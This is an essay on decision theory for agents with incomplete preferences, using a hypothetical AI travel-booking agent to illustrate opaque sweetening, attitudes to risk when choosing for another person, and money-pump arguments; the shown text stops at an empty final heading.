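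Money can supply a common scale for utility functions. In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015) consider monetary gambles faced by someone with a set of utility functions. For each function they find the sure sum exactly as good as the gamble, and they value the gamble at the lowest of these sums. Someone who thinks an even chance of $10,000 could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 would pay at most $3,500 for it. Multiplying a utility function by 3 doesn't change the sure sum, so the choice of scale doesn't matter. As a counterpart to the earlier result, they also prove that preferences that meet the usual conditions except completeness have exactly one cautious completion, which uses the same set of utility functions.

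In that paper, more money is better on every function, so the functions can disagree only about risk. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, extend the rule to bundles of money and goods, which is closer to Mira's situation. Suppose that a score of 0 means no trip and that each point is worth a constant €20 on u1 and €60 on u2. Lisbon with the voucher is then worth €220 on u1 and €180 on u2, Madrid €100 and €300, and Barcelona €40 and €600. The lowest values for the three trips are €180, €100 and €40, so the agent books Lisbon with the voucher.

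The result depends on using money as the unit. If the unit is instead an architecture tour, worth half a point on u1 and two points on u2, the voucher trip is worth 22 tours on u1 and 1.5 on u2, Madrid 10 and 2.5, and Barcelona 4 and 5. Barcelona then has the highest minimum. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that choosing money as the unit is not entirely neutral. Another good gives the same answer only if its price is the same in every model, as the price of euros in dollars would be. Mira's models differ precisely in how they trade off money against architecture.

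The rule also affects trading. On these figures a tour is worth €10 on u1 and €120 on u2, so a cautious agent would pay at most €10 for a tour Mira doesn't have and demand at least €120 for one she does. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues offer this as an explanation of the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The agent in effect favours whatever Mira already holds, much as with Bewley's inertia, even though the ranking has no gaps.

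Caution is also a trait of the person choosing. Gilboa and colleagues present their axioms as suggestions and say that culture or personality may affect which ones people accept. If an agent applies the worst-case rule for Mira without knowing her attitude, it assumes how cautious she is as well as how she ranks the options.

### Unknown preferences and invented ones

Averaging is most convincing when Mira has a settled ranking and the agent is unsure what it is. Suppose again that her past bookings make u1 99 per cent likely. The probability-weighted average is 10.92 for Lisbon with the voucher and 2.08 for Barcelona, while an agent following the worst-case rule ignores the probabilities and books Madrid. The scale problem remains in principle, because the agent must compare how much a wrong booking would matter to each sort of traveller she might be. But a u2 point would have to be worth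 more than 127 u1 points to change the booking. When the evidence is this lopsided, a rough comparison based on what such travellers pay for their trips is enough.

Where there is a true gap, there are no correct weights to estimate. Equal weights imply that Mira ranks plain Lisbon and Barcelona equally and prefers the voucher trip to Barcelona, but neither is true of her. Other weights would only move the tie. Wang imagines ethicists who agree about everything, including that no precise set of weights is correct. An agent that weighs fairness and efficiency at exactly 50:50 departs from their view, and it can't justify doing so as a way to settle a disagreement or reduce ignorance, because the ethicists have neither.

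A defender of averaging can reply that the agent has to book something, and that openly chosen weights are better than a hidden tie-break. I think the first point is right. Wang describes self-driving cars that constantly choose a path by minimising a weighted sum of penalties for falling short on safety, comfort, progress and other aims. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. A car in traffic can't stop to ask its passengers how much they value comfort, so it needs some complete rule.

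The reply doesn't show that the completed ranking belongs to Mira. If the agent stores only the averages, a later system will find that she "prefers" Lisbon with the voucher to Barcelona by one point, and it will have no reason to ask her about the choice or check whether she has changed her mind. Sellers would also learn that a small voucher wins every customer who is torn. Gilboa and colleagues keep the two rankings apart, and the agent can do the same by booking from the complete ranking while keeping the model set as its record of what Mira prefers. When she asks why she is going to Lisbon, it can tell her that it weighted food and architecture equally, and on what scale, instead of saying that she wanted Lisbon.

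## Choosing under risk when outcomes are unranked

In most of the choices so far, Mira's agent has known how each trip would turn out. Real bookings carry risks, since a hotel may be noisy or a strike may close the museums. With a single utility function, the agent would average the utility of each option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and choose the option with the highest average. With several value models, it can do this for each one, but philosophers disagree about whether it must choose an option that has the highest average on every model.

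### Two boxes and a voucher

Hare (2010) introduced the problem in *Take the sugar* with two prizes, a coin and two opaque boxes. In Mira's version, someone tosses a fair coin to decide which box gets a Lisbon ticket and which gets a Barcelona ticket. The agent doesn't see which ticket is in which box. A voucher worth one point on both models then goes on top of the left box, in plain view. The agent may take one box for Mira.

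| | Heads | Tails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left box | Lisbon with voucher (11, 3) | Barcelona with voucher (3, 11) | (7, 7) |
| Right box | Barcelona (2, 10) | Lisbon (10, 2) | (6, 6) |

Both models rate the left box one point higher. But if the coin landed heads, the left box holds Lisbon with the voucher and the right box holds Barcelona, and Mira doesn't rank these options. If it landed tails, each model rates the other box higher, and she still has no preference. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, because the voucher sweetens an option whose contents are hidden. They agree that the agent may take the left box but disagree about whether it must.

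### Judging the overall prospect

An option's prospect is the list of its possible outcomes with their probabilities. Hare cautiously favours prospectism, which judges options by their prospects alone. As Bales and colleagues state the rule, an act is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on some completion of the person's preferences that keeps all the ones they already have. In effect, prospectism applies permissive choice to expected scores.

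Prospectism forbids choosing the right box. Each box has an even chance of holding each city, so the utilities of the cities themselves cancel out when the boxes are compared. The left box has the higher expected utility, by half of what the voucher adds to Lisbon plus half of what it adds to Barcelona. Both amounts are positive on every utility function consistent with Mira's preference for vouchers.

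One of Hare's arguments for this verdict is about reasons:

1. The voucher is a reason to take the left box rather than the right.
2. The agent knows of no reason to take the right box rather than the left, because anything the right box might hold, the left might hold too.
3. It is impermissible to do something one has no reason to do when one has a reason to do something else.
4. So the agent must take the left box.

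Bales and colleagues accept the third premise but reject the first. In their view, a voucher is a reason only if it makes the whole outcome better than the alternative, and it doesn't do so in either state. They give an example in which counting the ingredients of an outcome separately goes wrong. After a house fire, a charity offers a woman one of two boxes, whose contents depend on a coin flip. On heads, the left box holds a gift card for a casual clothes shop, the right box holds one for a suit shop, and the charity adds a suit to each. On tails, the cards are swapped and no suits are added. The right box also contains a dollar either way. She wants a suit together with casual clothes by far the most, and only the left box can give her that. Yet if she counts the ingredients separately, both boxes offer the same chances of each card and of a suit, so the argument would wrongly have her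 take the box with the dollar.

The example shows that we have to count reasons over whole outcomes, but the argument for Mira's left box still holds when we do. Each trip the left box might hold is an improved version of an equally likely trip in the right box. The woman's boxes don't match up this way, because nothing in her right box corresponds to the suit with the casual card.

In the other argument, Hare compares the two boxes with a single one. Suppose a coin decides which ticket goes into the only box, and the agent can take that box with or without the voucher. It should obviously take the voucher. These two options have the same prospects as the left and right boxes respectively, so if prospects determine what is permissible, the agent must take the left box too.

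Bales and colleagues reply that the single box is an easy choice because the voucher improves the outcome whichever ticket is inside, regardless of the odds. They test this by replacing the coin with a die. The agent should still take the voucher when there is one box. With two boxes, suppose the left box has only a 1/6 chance of holding the Lisbon ticket. Its expected scores are then about (4.3, 9.7) and the right box's are about (8.7, 3.3), so the models disagree and prospectism allows either box. For Mira, both models favour the left box only when its chance of holding the Lisbon ticket is between 7/16 and 9/16.

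They are surprised that the verdict is so sensitive to the odds, but a prospectist can explain why. At uneven odds, Mira's choice of box affects her chances of each city, and she doesn't rank the cities. At even odds, her choice doesn't affect those chances, so the boxes differ only in the voucher.

### Judging each state separately

The opposing view is state-by-state deference, which Hare calls deferentialism. Its main argument runs as follows:

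1. If the agent could look inside, it would find two trips that Mira doesn't rank, and it could permissibly take either.
2. The agent knows this without looking.
3. One may defer to the preferences of someone who is fully informed and cares about the same things.
4. So the agent may take the right box.

Bales and colleagues defend the same verdict with a condition they call Competitiveness, under which an act is permissible if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. The right box meets this condition on both heads and tails, so Competitiveness permits taking it, although prospectism forbids it. They apply the condition only where the act doesn't affect the probabilities of the states. Without this restriction, someone who hears an air-raid siren could reason that she will either die or survive, that in either case she would rather not sit in a shelter,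 and so that she may ignore the siren.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, reaches the same conclusion. She argues that people care about good outcomes and calculate expected values only because they don't know which act will bring the best one. Under her principle, LINK, when value is all that matters, someone must choose an option if they are certain it will bring about greater value, and may choose either if they are certain that neither will. For example, a doctor who knows that neither spinach nor kale is healthier than the other would overstep her role by insisting on spinach.

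In Schoenfield's example, a donor can fund either 50 extra meals a day for homeless people or an arts programme at a school in a poor district, and the two options are on a par. One charity's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. She then sees a traveller with a heavy suitcase walking east. Every value function gives driving east the higher expected value, because she could offer him a lift. LINK still allows her to drive west, since she knows that adding the lift to either donation wouldn't make it better than the other. Schoenfield acknowledges that many people think the donor should go east, and suggests that driving west might reveal a bad character without being impermissible.

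LINK applies only when the chooser is certain that neither outcome is better. As Schoenfield notes, if the donor thought one programme might be better than the other, or that the two might be exactly equal, then on a plausible theory she should go east. Suppose u1 and u2 are an AI agent's guesses about a ranking that Mira already has. Then one box holds the better trip, and the left box has the higher expected score whichever guess is right. An agent that has seen only a few of Mira's bookings can seldom appeal to LINK, because it can seldom be sure that its models of her disagree because of a real gap in her preferences.

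### Four principles that cannot all hold

The two views can't be combined. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, shows this with four principles, each of which looks reasonable alone.

- Neutrality: a person should be indifferent between two options that offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Without the voucher, the left box would offer exactly what the right box does, so Mira should be indifferent between them.
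- Strict dominance: she should prefer an option that is better in every state. So she should prefer the left box with the voucher to the left box without it.
- Sensitivity to sweetening: if she prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, she should prefer X to Z. So she should prefer the left box with the voucher to the right box.
- Never worse: nothing requires her to prefer one option to another that is never worse. The right box is never worse, so nothing requires her to prefer the left.

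The last two conclusions contradict each other. Doody traces the conflict to a disagreement about why heads and tails matter. Supporters of neutrality think heads and tails matter only because they determine how likely each outcome is. Supporters of the never-worse principle think heads and tails also matter because they determine which outcomes the chooser is really comparing, and so what she can know about that comparison in advance. Doody places Hare and Ralf Bader in the first camp, along with Wlodek Rabinowicz, who argues for a very similar principle he calls Permutation. Bales and Schoenfield belong to the second.

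### Swapping the cities one step at a time

Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, first question the premise about deferring to an informed person. Suppose two offers both send Mira to Lisbon, one with a voucher if a coin lands heads and the other with a voucher if it lands tails. She should be indifferent between them now, even though she won't be once she knows how the coin landed. Francis and Gustafsson note that Rabinowicz also makes this point. Similarly, a fully informed person would always rather have backed the right side of a coin than not have bet, yet declining to bet can be the only rational choice. So people can't adopt every attitude that they know they would have with full information. Francis and Gustafsson ask why a lack of preference should carry over from the informed person when a lack of indifference doesn't, and defenders of the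 premise need to answer that question.

Their positive argument starts from choices without preference gaps. A third trip, a wet weekend in an airport hotel, ranks below either city in both models. It is hard to deny that Mira should be indifferent between "Lisbon on heads, hotel on tails" and the reverse. The same holds for Barcelona and the hotel. Now suppose the trip depends on a ball drawn from an urn with equal numbers of red, green and blue balls.

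| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lisbon | Barcelona | Hotel |
| 2 | Hotel | Barcelona | Lisbon |
| 3 | Barcelona | Hotel | Lisbon |
| 4 | Barcelona | Lisbon | Hotel |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by a swap between the hotel and a city. Under the sure-thing principle, Mira can ignore any colour on which two gambles give the same trip, so she should be indifferent at each step. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth. Both give her the hotel on blue, so she can ignore that colour too, which leaves a swap of Lisbon and Barcelona. She should therefore be indifferent between the two boxes before the voucher arrives and prefer the left one afterwards.

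Anyone who wants to permit choosing the right box must reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the harmless swaps with the hotel. Francis and Gustafsson concede that transitivity may be less compelling once preferences can have gaps. But each of the three still seems harder to give up than Competitiveness.

Schoenfield accuses theories that violate LINK of an "expected-value fetish". Francis and Gustafsson reply by accusing the other side of an "overall-ranking fetish". On price and food, the left box is 9 points ahead if the coin lands heads and 7 behind if it lands tails. On architecture, it is 7 behind on heads and 9 ahead on tails. The left box is therefore better on balance for both of Mira's concerns. State-by-state deference loses this information because in each state it records only that she has no overall preference.

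A stronger version of Competitiveness is in more serious trouble. Bales and colleagues find it plausible that when some acts are competitive and others aren't, one must choose a competitive act. Consider three gambles on the same urn:

| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lisbon with voucher | Barcelona | Lisbon |
| B | Lisbon | Lisbon with voucher | Barcelona |
| C | Barcelona | Lisbon | Lisbon with voucher |

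A is better than B on red, and Mira doesn't rank the two trips on the other two colours, so the stronger rule requires A over B. It likewise requires B over C and C over A. Francis and Gustafsson use this cycle against the principle. Competitiveness itself avoids the cycle because it permits acts but never requires them.

### Paying to keep the voucher

This does not mean that an agent should always follow expected scores. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, another paper by Doody, first defends prospectism against the never-worse principle and then presents a harder case. Suppose the agent can either pay a fee worth 0.1 points on each model to get the left box, or roll a die for free and take the right box on a one and the left box on anything else.

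Paying has an expected score of 6.9 on both models, while rolling has 5/6 × 7 + 1/6 × 6, or about 6.83. Prospectism therefore requires the agent to pay. But rolling has a five-in-six chance of giving Mira the same trip and voucher without the fee, and on a one it gives her a trip that she doesn't rank below the one she gets by paying. Rolling is never worse and will probably be better. Doody concludes that rolling must be permissible and that a rule forbidding it fails to reflect what the agent knows.

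The prospectist's best answer is that the fee buys insurance. If both boxes held Lisbon tickets, nobody would object to paying a tenth of a voucher to avoid a one-in-six chance of losing a whole one. But here, whenever Mira loses the voucher she also gets the other city, so she never ends up with a trip she likes less.

An agent can take the left box without settling this. Stochastic dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson defend, ranks one gamble above another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of outcome and more likely to reach at least one. Under this principle, Mira prefers the left box to the right. The principle doesn't rank paying against rolling, because paying rules out a voucher trip without the fee, and rolling risks a trip without a voucher.

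### When neither prize is better but the gamble is

A coin toss between Lisbon with the voucher and Barcelona beats Madrid at (5, 5) on both models, although Mira prefers neither outcome to Madrid. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) examines Negative Dominance, the principle that a person may prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. This principle would rule out preferring the toss to Madrid. It would still allow a preference for the left box over the right, because the left might hold Lisbon with the voucher and the right might hold Lisbon without it. An agent could therefore insist on the left box and still refuse to rank the toss above Madrid.

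In Lederman's example, a collector can keep what she has or play a coin-flip game. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, but she wouldn't prefer either trade to what she has. Lederman finds it bizarre that she could be unable to rank the two trades and her current collection, yet clearly prefer a coin flip between the trades to keeping what she has.

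However, he goes on to show that agreeing with him has drawbacks. Suppose the collector values each additional marble or matchstick equally and doesn't care about chance for its own sake.

1. She is then indifferent between what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same goes for marbles.
2. By independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries, she is also indifferent between what she has and a four-sided die that combines these gambles: four matchsticks won, four matchsticks lost, four marbles won, four marbles lost.
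3. Now improve the die by adding four marbles to the result that loses matchsticks and four matchsticks to the result that loses marbles. She prefers the improved die to what she has.
4. Two of its results now give her four extra matchsticks and either no change in marbles or a loss of four, which averages to a loss of two. The other two do the same with marbles and matchsticks exchanged. By independence, the improved die is exactly as good as the original game.

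So she should prefer the game after all, unless independence fails, as it does in a theory Lederman develops. An agent that computes expected scores on each value model accepts independence and therefore rejects Negative Dominance. Rejecting Negative Dominance may be right. Francis and Gustafsson describe a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone might sensibly prefer the job to the toss even if she couldn't rank it against either of the toss's possible outcomes.

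### Taking a box for someone else

Suppose Mira's agent takes the right box. She opens it, finds a Barcelona ticket and asks about the voucher. The agent can truthfully reply that the other box held a trip she doesn't prefer to this one, and that it could have said the same if the coin had landed the other way. But it could also have said this if it had taken the left box, so the reply gives no reason for choosing the right one. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* makes the same point on behalf of prospectism: only someone who takes the sweetened box can give a reason for their choice. People needn't always explain the choices they make for themselves, but an agent spending someone else's money should be able to explain its choices.

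Competitiveness and LINK concern whether a chooser is rational. If they are correct, Mira could leave the voucher behind without being irrational. It doesn't follow that her agent may leave it behind for her, just as her freedom to waste her own money doesn't permit her accountant to waste it. Schoenfield restricts LINK to cases where only value matters, and an agent's duty of care towards its principal matters too.

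Moreover, Mira probably has a preference between the boxes. In the representation of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, a person whose models all give one lottery the higher expected score prefers that lottery. An agent that uses a model set this way can't take the right box without going against her. To defend taking it, the agent would have to say that the models describe only her attitude to known trips and that she has no view about sealed boxes. It can ask her, and if she says she would rather have the box with the voucher, the philosophical dispute no longer matters for this booking.

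A dishonest company could exploit this permission much as it could exploit permissive choice. If its agents always took the right-hand box for a hundred customers like Mira, about half the customers would still go to each city, but the company could keep a hundred vouchers.

If the agent can look inside before choosing, it may take either box, even on the prospectist's view. It seems odd that looking could remove an obligation when the agent already knew it would find an unranked pair. But looking also gives the agent a new reason. If it sees a Barcelona ticket in the right box, it can choose that box for the buildings, which it couldn't do when the left box was just as likely to hold that ticket.

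Choosing under risk is harder when an agent acts for several people. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue in *Share the Sugar* that if outcomes can be incomparable, a weak version of Negative Dominance conflicts with a weak version of ex ante Pareto. The latter holds that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Suppose an agent books for two friends who both want to take a gamble in which a coin toss decides who gains four points and who loses two. If neither possible result can be ranked against doing nothing, then neither is better than doing nothing. Under Negative Dominance, the gamble is therefore not better either, even though both friends prefer it. Tarsney and colleagues treat the conflict as an argument against incomparability. For an agent whose principals have all agreed to a gamble, it seems a better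 reason to give up Negative Dominance than to reject incomparability.

### Whose attitude to risk should govern

Two people can value every outcome alike and still differ in their willingness to take risks. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, asks whose attitude to risk should guide the decision when one chooses for the other. Her example is a patient who values every remaining year of life equally. One treatment will certainly shorten his life by two years. The other has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it. The second shortens his life by less on average (1.8 years), but many decision theorists now think a rational person could choose either.

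For the two boxes, it makes no difference whose attitude the agent adopts. On each model, the left box offers an even chance of 11 or 3 and the right an even chance of 10 or 2, so the cautious and the bold alike should prefer the left. The choice between Madrid and the coin toss is different. In Lara Buchak's theory, which Thoma describes, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

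where p is the chance of the better outcome and r measures the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility, and the toss scores 6.5 on both models against Madrid's 5. If r(p) = p², an even chance counts for only a quarter. The toss then scores 2 + 1/4 × 9 = 4.25 on u1 and 3 + 1/4 × 7 = 4.75 on u2, and both models favour Madrid. The calculation assumes that the scores measure only how much Mira values each trip. If the agent learned them from her choices between lotteries, they already reflect her caution, and it would be a mistake to apply r as well.

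Thoma distinguishes three answers to her question. On the permissive answer, the chooser may apply any rational attitude to risk, including their own. Luc Bovens defends a cautious version of this answer by appealing to the responsibility people feel for what happens to others while they are in charge. His argument seems hard to apply to an AI agent that has no such feelings, and the permissive answer would in practice let whoever built the agent choose its attitude to risk.

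On the second answer, the chooser must take one particular attitude to risk, whatever the person's own attitude is. A designer who adopted this answer would set a single risk policy for every user. Its main defenders apply it only when the person's attitude is unknown. Buchak holds that the chooser should then be as cautious as anyone reasonably could be, because nobody can complain about too much caution within reasonable limits. Thoma finds that this asymmetry between caution and risk-taking needs more justification than Buchak gives. She also reports Lisa Hecht's objection that a gamble can be permissible if it offers a badly off person a chance of a minimally decent life.

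The third answer is to defer to the person's own attitude to risk, or to one's best guess about it after taking reasonable steps to find out. Its supporters argue that her attitude helps determine which gambles are in her interest, or that overriding it would fail to respect her autonomy. People don't reliably defer in this way when they choose for others. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, which found that what people choose for others has relatively little to do with what they predict those others would choose. Some of the studies found a shift towards caution and others a shift towards risk.

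Thoma's own contribution is to ask whether an attitude to risk is something a person values in itself or only a means to other things. Suppose someone gives the cautious patient the riskier treatment and he loses no years of life. If he cares about the risk itself, he has still lost something that mattered to him, and the usual reasons for deferring to people's values apply. If he is cautious only as a way to get more years of life, he has got everything he wanted, and it is less clear that anyone choosing for him had to use the same method. Someone shopping for him would likewise not have to copy his habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces.

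The first kind of attitude, such as any dislike Mira has of coin tosses, belongs in the value models. For the second kind, Thoma suggests that the duty to defer may be stronger when someone makes a choice that would ordinarily be another person's, as a booking agent does. This is a reason to defer to Mira's attitude if the agent knows it. If it doesn't, it can include both a cautious and a neutral version of each value model in the set. All four versions still favour the left box, but the two neutral versions rank the toss above Madrid and the two cautious ones rank it below. Because they disagree, the agent should not use the toss to rule out Madrid until it has asked Mira how she feels about gambling with a weekend.

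## Repeated choices and avoidable losses

Suppose Mira's agent has booked Lisbon with the voucher, at (11, 3), on a travel site that lets customers swap trips for free. On Monday the site offers Barcelona. Permissive choice lets the agent accept, because Barcelona ranks higher on u2. On Tuesday the site offers plain Lisbon in exchange for Barcelona, and the agent may accept again, because plain Lisbon ranks higher on u1. Mira now has a trip at (10, 2), one point worse on both models than her original booking. Dominance would also have allowed both swaps, since each was between two trips she doesn't rank.

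The loss can grow over repeated swaps. Suppose the site charges half a voucher for every swap between Barcelona and Lisbon with the voucher, in either direction. The fee is too small to settle the choice between the cities, so the agent may keep paying it. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide on each of twenty offers, it will accept about ten, and Mira will lose the equivalent of about five vouchers.

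The same thing can happen without any swaps. Say the agent books two weekends, and their scores add up. For the first it can choose Barcelona or Lisbon with the voucher, and for the second, Barcelona or plain Lisbon. If it books Barcelona and then plain Lisbon, each booking ranks first on one of Mira's models, but her total is (12, 12). Lisbon with the voucher followed by Barcelona would have given her the same two cities plus the voucher, for a total of (13, 13).

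### The money-pump argument for completeness

Philosophers use the term "money pump" for a series of trades that drains someone in this way. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of an academic who prefers an assistant professorship to a full one because it pays more, but prefers an associate professorship to an assistant one, and a full professorship to an associate one, for the prestige. A dean who charges $20 per exchange can move this academic from full professor to assistant, then to associate, and back to the original contract, $60 poorer.

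These preferences form a cycle, so they compel the academic to accept every exchange. Mira's preferences contain no cycle, and they only permit her agent to accept. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the victim to go along at every step, and non-forcing if the victim may go along but could also rationally stop. He concedes that non-forcing pumps make poor schemes for exploitation, because Mira's agent might stop at Barcelona, and the seller would then have done nothing but exchange one trip for another. (A seller who can repeat the offer and charge for each swap has better prospects.)

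He still thinks that gaps are irrational, and he argues for this by turning the permitted loss into a forced one. Applied to Mira's swaps, his main premises are these:

1. A gap survives some small worsening of either option. Mira still has no preference between Lisbon and Barcelona when Lisbon loses its voucher.
2. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. The two swaps together are therefore irrational.
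3. If a series of choices is irrational, but the chooser's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
4. What it is rational to choose depends only on what the chooser can still reach. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability. By Tuesday the voucher trip is gone, so it can't be irrational to swap Barcelona for plain Lisbon, and the mistake must have been Monday's swap.
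5. Whether Monday's swap is rational doesn't depend on what the agent in fact does on Tuesday. The swap is therefore irrational even if the agent goes on to keep Barcelona.

These premises lead to a principle of precaution. Someone who can keep an option should not give it up for a later choice between a worse version of it and something she doesn't prefer to it. An agent that follows this principle refuses Monday's swap, but it can fall into a different trap. Suppose the agent holds Lisbon with the voucher and knows that a seller will make four offers in turn, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one.

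| Order | Trip offered | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain Lisbon | (10, 2) |
| 2 | Lisbon with a worse hotel | (9, 1) |
| 3 | Barcelona | (2, 10) |
| 4 | Barcelona with a worse hotel | (1, 9) |

If the agent refuses all four, Mira keeps the voucher trip at (11, 3). But suppose it works backwards from the last offer:

- When the seller offers Barcelona with the worse hotel, Mira doesn't rank it against the voucher trip, so the agent might take it.
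- When the seller offers the better Barcelona trip, refusing might therefore leave her with the worse one, and it can't bring her anything she prefers to the better one. Precaution requires the agent to accept.
- When the seller offers Lisbon with the worse hotel, the only real alternative is now Barcelona. Mira doesn't rank these two, so the agent might accept.
- When the seller offers plain Lisbon, refusing might leave her with the worse hotel, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to plain Lisbon. Precaution requires the agent to accept.

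The agent must therefore give up a voucher that it could have kept by saying no four times. To conclude that gaps are irrational in general, Gustafsson adds the premise that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He argues that rationality shouldn't depend on luck. A designer has less reason to accept this premise, because the likelihood of meeting such a seller affects how much protection is worth building.

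### Remembering what the agent turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that these arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. His own policy for agents with gaps rejects separability by forbidding them to settle on an option worse than one they have already turned down. On Tuesday, Mira's agent remembers the voucher trip, sees that plain Lisbon is worse on both models, and keeps Barcelona.

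Gustafsson regards a lost opportunity of this kind as a sunk cost. Mira can no longer have the voucher trip, so it is hard to see why it should affect a choice between two others. The reply is that the agent uses its memory only when Mira prefers neither trip, so the memory never leads it to take a trip she likes less than another on offer. The academic with cyclic preferences can't give this reply. Refusing the last exchange would save some money, but it would mean keeping the associate contract while preferring to pay for the full professorship.

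Looking back at rejected options doesn't prevent every avoidable loss. Suppose the agent holds plain Lisbon and knows it can swap for free to Barcelona, and then from Barcelona to Lisbon with the voucher, also for free. It hasn't turned anything down yet, so Thornley's policy lets it keep plain Lisbon. Bewley's inertia, which keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better on every model, requires it to keep plain Lisbon if it judges each swap separately. Mira may therefore miss the voucher under either rule.

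Thornley's more general Caprice Rule covers this case. The agent compares whole series of choices, discards any whose result is dominated by that of another available series, and picks freely among the rest. If it holds the plain Lisbon trip, it has to swap to Barcelona, after which it may stop or go on to the voucher trip. With the seller's four offers, the undominated results are Barcelona and the voucher trip, so the agent refuses both Lisbon offers and then either accepts Barcelona or refuses the rest too. The rule already prevents it from choosing the Barcelona trip with the worse hotel, so it needs no other precaution against that trip.

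For the two weekends, the Caprice Rule excludes only Barcelona followed by plain Lisbon. Suppose the agent had already booked Barcelona for the first weekend when Mira mentioned the second. If it then refused any total worse than one she could have had, it would have to send her to Barcelona again, for a total of (4, 20) instead of (12, 12). She doesn't rank these totals, so this wouldn't go against her preferences. But I don't see why an expired voucher should determine where she spends the second weekend, and here the complaint about sunk costs seems fair. The best case for considering past options is that a seller who knows the agent will do so gains nothing by splitting one bad offer into two that look harmless, but nobody split these weekends to trick her.

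### Making a plan and keeping to it

The Caprice Rule works only if the agent carries out the series of choices it picked. In 1990 Edward McClennen defended this practice, which he called resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes it as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. They can cooperate by committing to rule out certain later decisions, or by following earlier selves' recommendations, perhaps only up to a point. According to the paper, a fundamental problem is whether people are psychologically capable of this.

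That problem is milder where preferences have gaps, because on Tuesday the agent has no preference for plain Lisbon that it would have to resist. But the plan is still harder to compute. Dynamic programming, the usual shortcut for planning, solves the last decision first and works backwards, treating each later decision as a self-contained problem. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* points out that later decisions are no longer self-contained if there is any cooperation between selves, so dynamic programming can at best help to find the plan.

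In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid such losses. The proof builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), where Bradley holds that rational preferences need not be complete or even transitive. They only have to be Suzumura consistent, which means that no chain of weak preferences that includes a strict one leads back to its starting point. Mira's preferences meet this condition, because the preferences shared by every model in a set are always transitive.

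Bradley's choice rule, strong maximality, removes every option to which the person prefers another, and then any option she considers equal to one already removed. Under Petersen's extension, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks a plan that is acceptable now and was not ruled out earlier, when a better plan was available. On Tuesday, Barcelona and plain Lisbon are both acceptable by themselves, but the agent keeps Barcelona because ending up with plain Lisbon was ruled out on Monday, when the better voucher trip was available.

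Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if they never permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Whether an agent has either property depends on how it handles future choices.

- An agent that never looks ahead and applies Bradley's rule to each choice is unexploitable as long as it knows what each option brings. But it isn't opportunistic, and it can drift from the voucher trip to plain Lisbon.
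- Suppose the agent compares all the plans open to it and reconsiders them at each step. With Dynamic Strong Maximality it is opportunistic, and it can still reach every undominated result. This also holds under risk, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- An agent may instead predict its own later choices and work backwards from them. With Dynamic Strong Maximality it is opportunistic even without that proviso, whereas Bradley's rule alone doesn't guarantee this.

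The theorems assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it assigns definite probabilities to whatever is uncertain. They show that Gustafsson's argument against gaps depends heavily on separability. They don't refute his argument, because a rule that takes earlier choices into account violates separability.

Offers the agent didn't anticipate are harder to handle. If it picks Barcelona over the voucher trip and the site then unexpectedly offers plain Lisbon, the agent must keep Barcelona to avoid the loss, and so behave as if Mira preferred Barcelona to plain Lisbon. Petersen calls this trammelling and asks whether it could gradually fill every gap in the preferences. If the unexpected choices involve only options the agent already knew about, its freedom to choose among the acceptable ones doesn't shrink. If new options appear, Petersen proves a limit on how far it can shrink.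 When the options are sorted into classes so that the person ranks everything within a class but nothing across classes, the agent will always be free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. Mira's four trips form three classes: the two Lisbon trips, Barcelona and Madrid.

The limit requires such a sorting to exist, and Mira's preferences soon rule one out. Lisbon with nine vouchers, at (19, 11), is better than both plain Lisbon and Barcelona, so it belongs in the same class as each of them, but those two can't share a class. Any principal whose gaps close after a large enough improvement has this problem, so Petersen's theorem gives a booking agent less assurance than it first appears to.

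### Whether filling the gaps would pay

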